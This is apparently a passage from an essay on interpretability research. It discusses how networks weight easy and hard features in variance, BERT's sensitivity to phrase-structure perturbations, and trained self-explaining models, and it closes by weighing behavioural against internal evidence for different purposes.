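Kumar and colleagues' networks behave alike but have different internal representations. A single network can also perform two tasks equally well but represent one much more strongly than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs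 was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the vectors and the hard feature for only about 5%.

For example, let e and h be independent features that are +1 or −1 equally often, and let the network's vector be (3e, h). The first entry has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total variance. A classifier can still read both features without error from the signs of the two entries.

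Because of this imbalance, methods that use variance as a sign of importance can give misleading results. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, showed two clusters for the easy feature and no visible effect of the hard one. Another common method compares networks by checking which inputs each represents as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features from the same inputs than like each other.

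This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these produce different intermediate vectors.

Lampinen and colleagues found similar imbalances in transformers trained to answer questions about sentences from a small English grammar. Near the output, the identity of the noun in a particular role accounted for more of the variance in the representations than whether the noun was singular or plural. They suggest this is because there are more possible nouns than grammatical numbers. The bias doesn't always favour easy features, since some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

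A weakly represented feature can still control the output. In one of the small networks, the researchers added or subtracted the average difference between vectors with and without a feature. This flipped the network's answer about that feature and left the other answer unchanged, except after very large edits to the hard feature. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller edit than flipping the answer about the easy one. Similarly, reversing h in the toy vector requires a change of 2, compared with 6 for e.

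These results should make us cautious about using R² to measure how well a description captures a network, because a description could omit the hard feature and still account for 95% of the variance. The same caution applies to Zhang and McCoy's equation, which left much of the variation at the period unexplained in some language models.

Probes trained for a named feature are less vulnerable, because they can find a low-variance direction if it separates the labels. But a researcher has to think of the feature first. Interventions don't solve this problem, since researchers usually use the same biased methods to choose what to alter. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, because if it performs a task with no known internal cause, the internal account is incomplete. Here behavioural evidence is the better guide, because the network was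 equally accurate on both features.

### Changing a sentence and measuring the vectors

Some experiments combine the two approaches. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) changed the order of words in sentences and measured how much the vectors changed at each layer of BERT. For example, swapping two phrases in "the old dog chased a small cat yesterday" gives "a small cat chased the old dog yesterday". Swapping "old dog chased" with "small cat yesterday", which are just as long but aren't phrases, gives "the small cat yesterday a old dog chased". If BERT's vectors reflect phrase structure, the second swap should change them more.

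The measure of disturbance is

‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

where Z contains the vectors of the original sentence and Z̃ those of the altered one, after each entry has been put on a common scale. P⁻¹ puts the words back in their original order, so that moving a vector doesn't count as changing it. T is the number of words, d is the length of each vector, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 0 means no change, and about 1.41 (√2) is what we would expect if the altered sentence's vectors were random and unrelated to the original ones.

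Swapping phrases changed BERT's representations less than swapping word sequences that were not phrases, even at words that had not moved. Alleman and colleagues also swapped neighbouring words. Swaps across a phrase boundary changed the representations more than swaps within a phrase, and the change grew with the number of boundaries crossed, especially in later layers. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. The effect of phrase boundaries remained after the researchers accounted for how often the two words occur together.

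A sentence with swapped phrases is usually still grammatical, while the control swap produces nonsense, so BERT may be reacting partly to how odd the text is. Deleting words has the same problem. The neighbouring-word experiment is stronger because both kinds of swap usually damage the sentence, though some swaps still sound worse than others. The measure also adds up all changes in the vectors, so a few strongly represented features can dominate it.

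The experiment also can't show whether BERT's vectors encode who chased whom. Swapping the dog and the cat reverses their roles, so vectors that encode those roles should change, and a smaller change doesn't mean a better representation. A researcher could check whether a probe trained to identify the chaser picks the other animal after the swap. Alleman and colleagues did apply probes to the altered sentences, and recovery of the parse tree tended to be worse when the vectors had changed more. Neither the size of the change nor the probe results show that BERT's output depends on the affected information.

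### Training a model to predict its own changes

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of both approaches as training data in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target, whose weights stayed fixed. In some experiments the explainer started as a copy of the target.

In one task, the explainer had to describe internal features: it received a direction from the target's vectors in place of a word and described what kind of text activates that direction, such as "city names". With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers converted the vectors to its format. Another language model assigned these scores, and its judgements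 agreed with human ones 81% of the time.

The other two tasks were to predict the effects of changes on the target model, Qwen3-8B. In the internal version, the researchers took a vector from a run on "Rome is the capital of", copied it into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and asked whether the answer would change and to what. In the input version, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and asked what would happen without it. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions.

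| Explainer | Changed internal vector | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the examples so that about half of the answers changed. A model's account of its decision can therefore be badly wrong before training, even when training can make its predictions fairly accurate.

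Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of matching models to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. The hint task may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. That prediction would be useful, but it wouldn't require knowing how Qwen reached its answer. This shortcut is less helpful for the internal changes, where the copy's lead over Llama was also smaller.

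The researchers trained a separate explainer for each task, so they didn't test whether a model's description of its features agrees with its account of which words matter. They could train one explainer to do both, ask it, for example, whether a feature it labels "subject" affects its answer when the nouns are swapped, and check the reply with an intervention.

### Choosing evidence for a purpose

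A person contesting a single decision mainly needs to know what would have changed it. If a rejected loan application succeeds once one statement is replaced with a plausible alternative, the applicant has evidence that anyone with access to the model can reproduce. Two networks that reach the same decision on every version of the application treat the applicant the same way, even if they are organised differently. A trained explainer could suggest which statements to test, but rerunning the model is more reliable, and Li and colleagues say that such explanations need checking in high-stakes settings. Internal evidence becomes more useful when the suspected reason isn't stated in the text. For example, a model might infer an applicant's sex from several details, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Changing how the model represents the applicant's sex could show whether it affects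 the decision, provided that the change leaves other information intact.

Debugging usually needs both behavioural tests and analysis of representations, because a failed test doesn't locate the fault. Kobayashi and colleagues' model already represented the variables it needed, so training it to identify them would have been wasted effort, but giving a second network access to them helped. After a repair, developers should test inputs not used in the repair. Two models with the same behaviour can respond very differently to the same further training, as Lehman and Stanley's networks show.

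The obvious way to start predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs is to test it on similar ones, but the test becomes less useful as the new inputs become less similar. Internal evidence can support predictions about less similar inputs if it identifies a mechanism that doesn't depend on particular words. Vegner and colleagues go further and write that representations, "not task performance," drive generalisation. This is plausible as a claim about causes, but it doesn't make a representation a reliable predictor. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode the right variables from a model that failed on new combinations. Erasure can also miss information that a model still uses, as in Lovering and Pavlick's failed causality test. A predicted success should still be checked on some of the new inputs.

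Settling a theoretical dispute has the strictest requirements. To support Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of a network, researchers would need to know its training data, show that it handles familiar words in positions where they never appeared in training, and find parts that keep their identity across those positions and control the network's answers. To refute their account, researchers would need the same behavioural success and convincing evidence that no structured representation causes it. A complete account of how the network produces its answers could provide that evidence, but an unsuccessful probe can't. So far, researchers have come close to a complete account only for small networks and narrow tasks.
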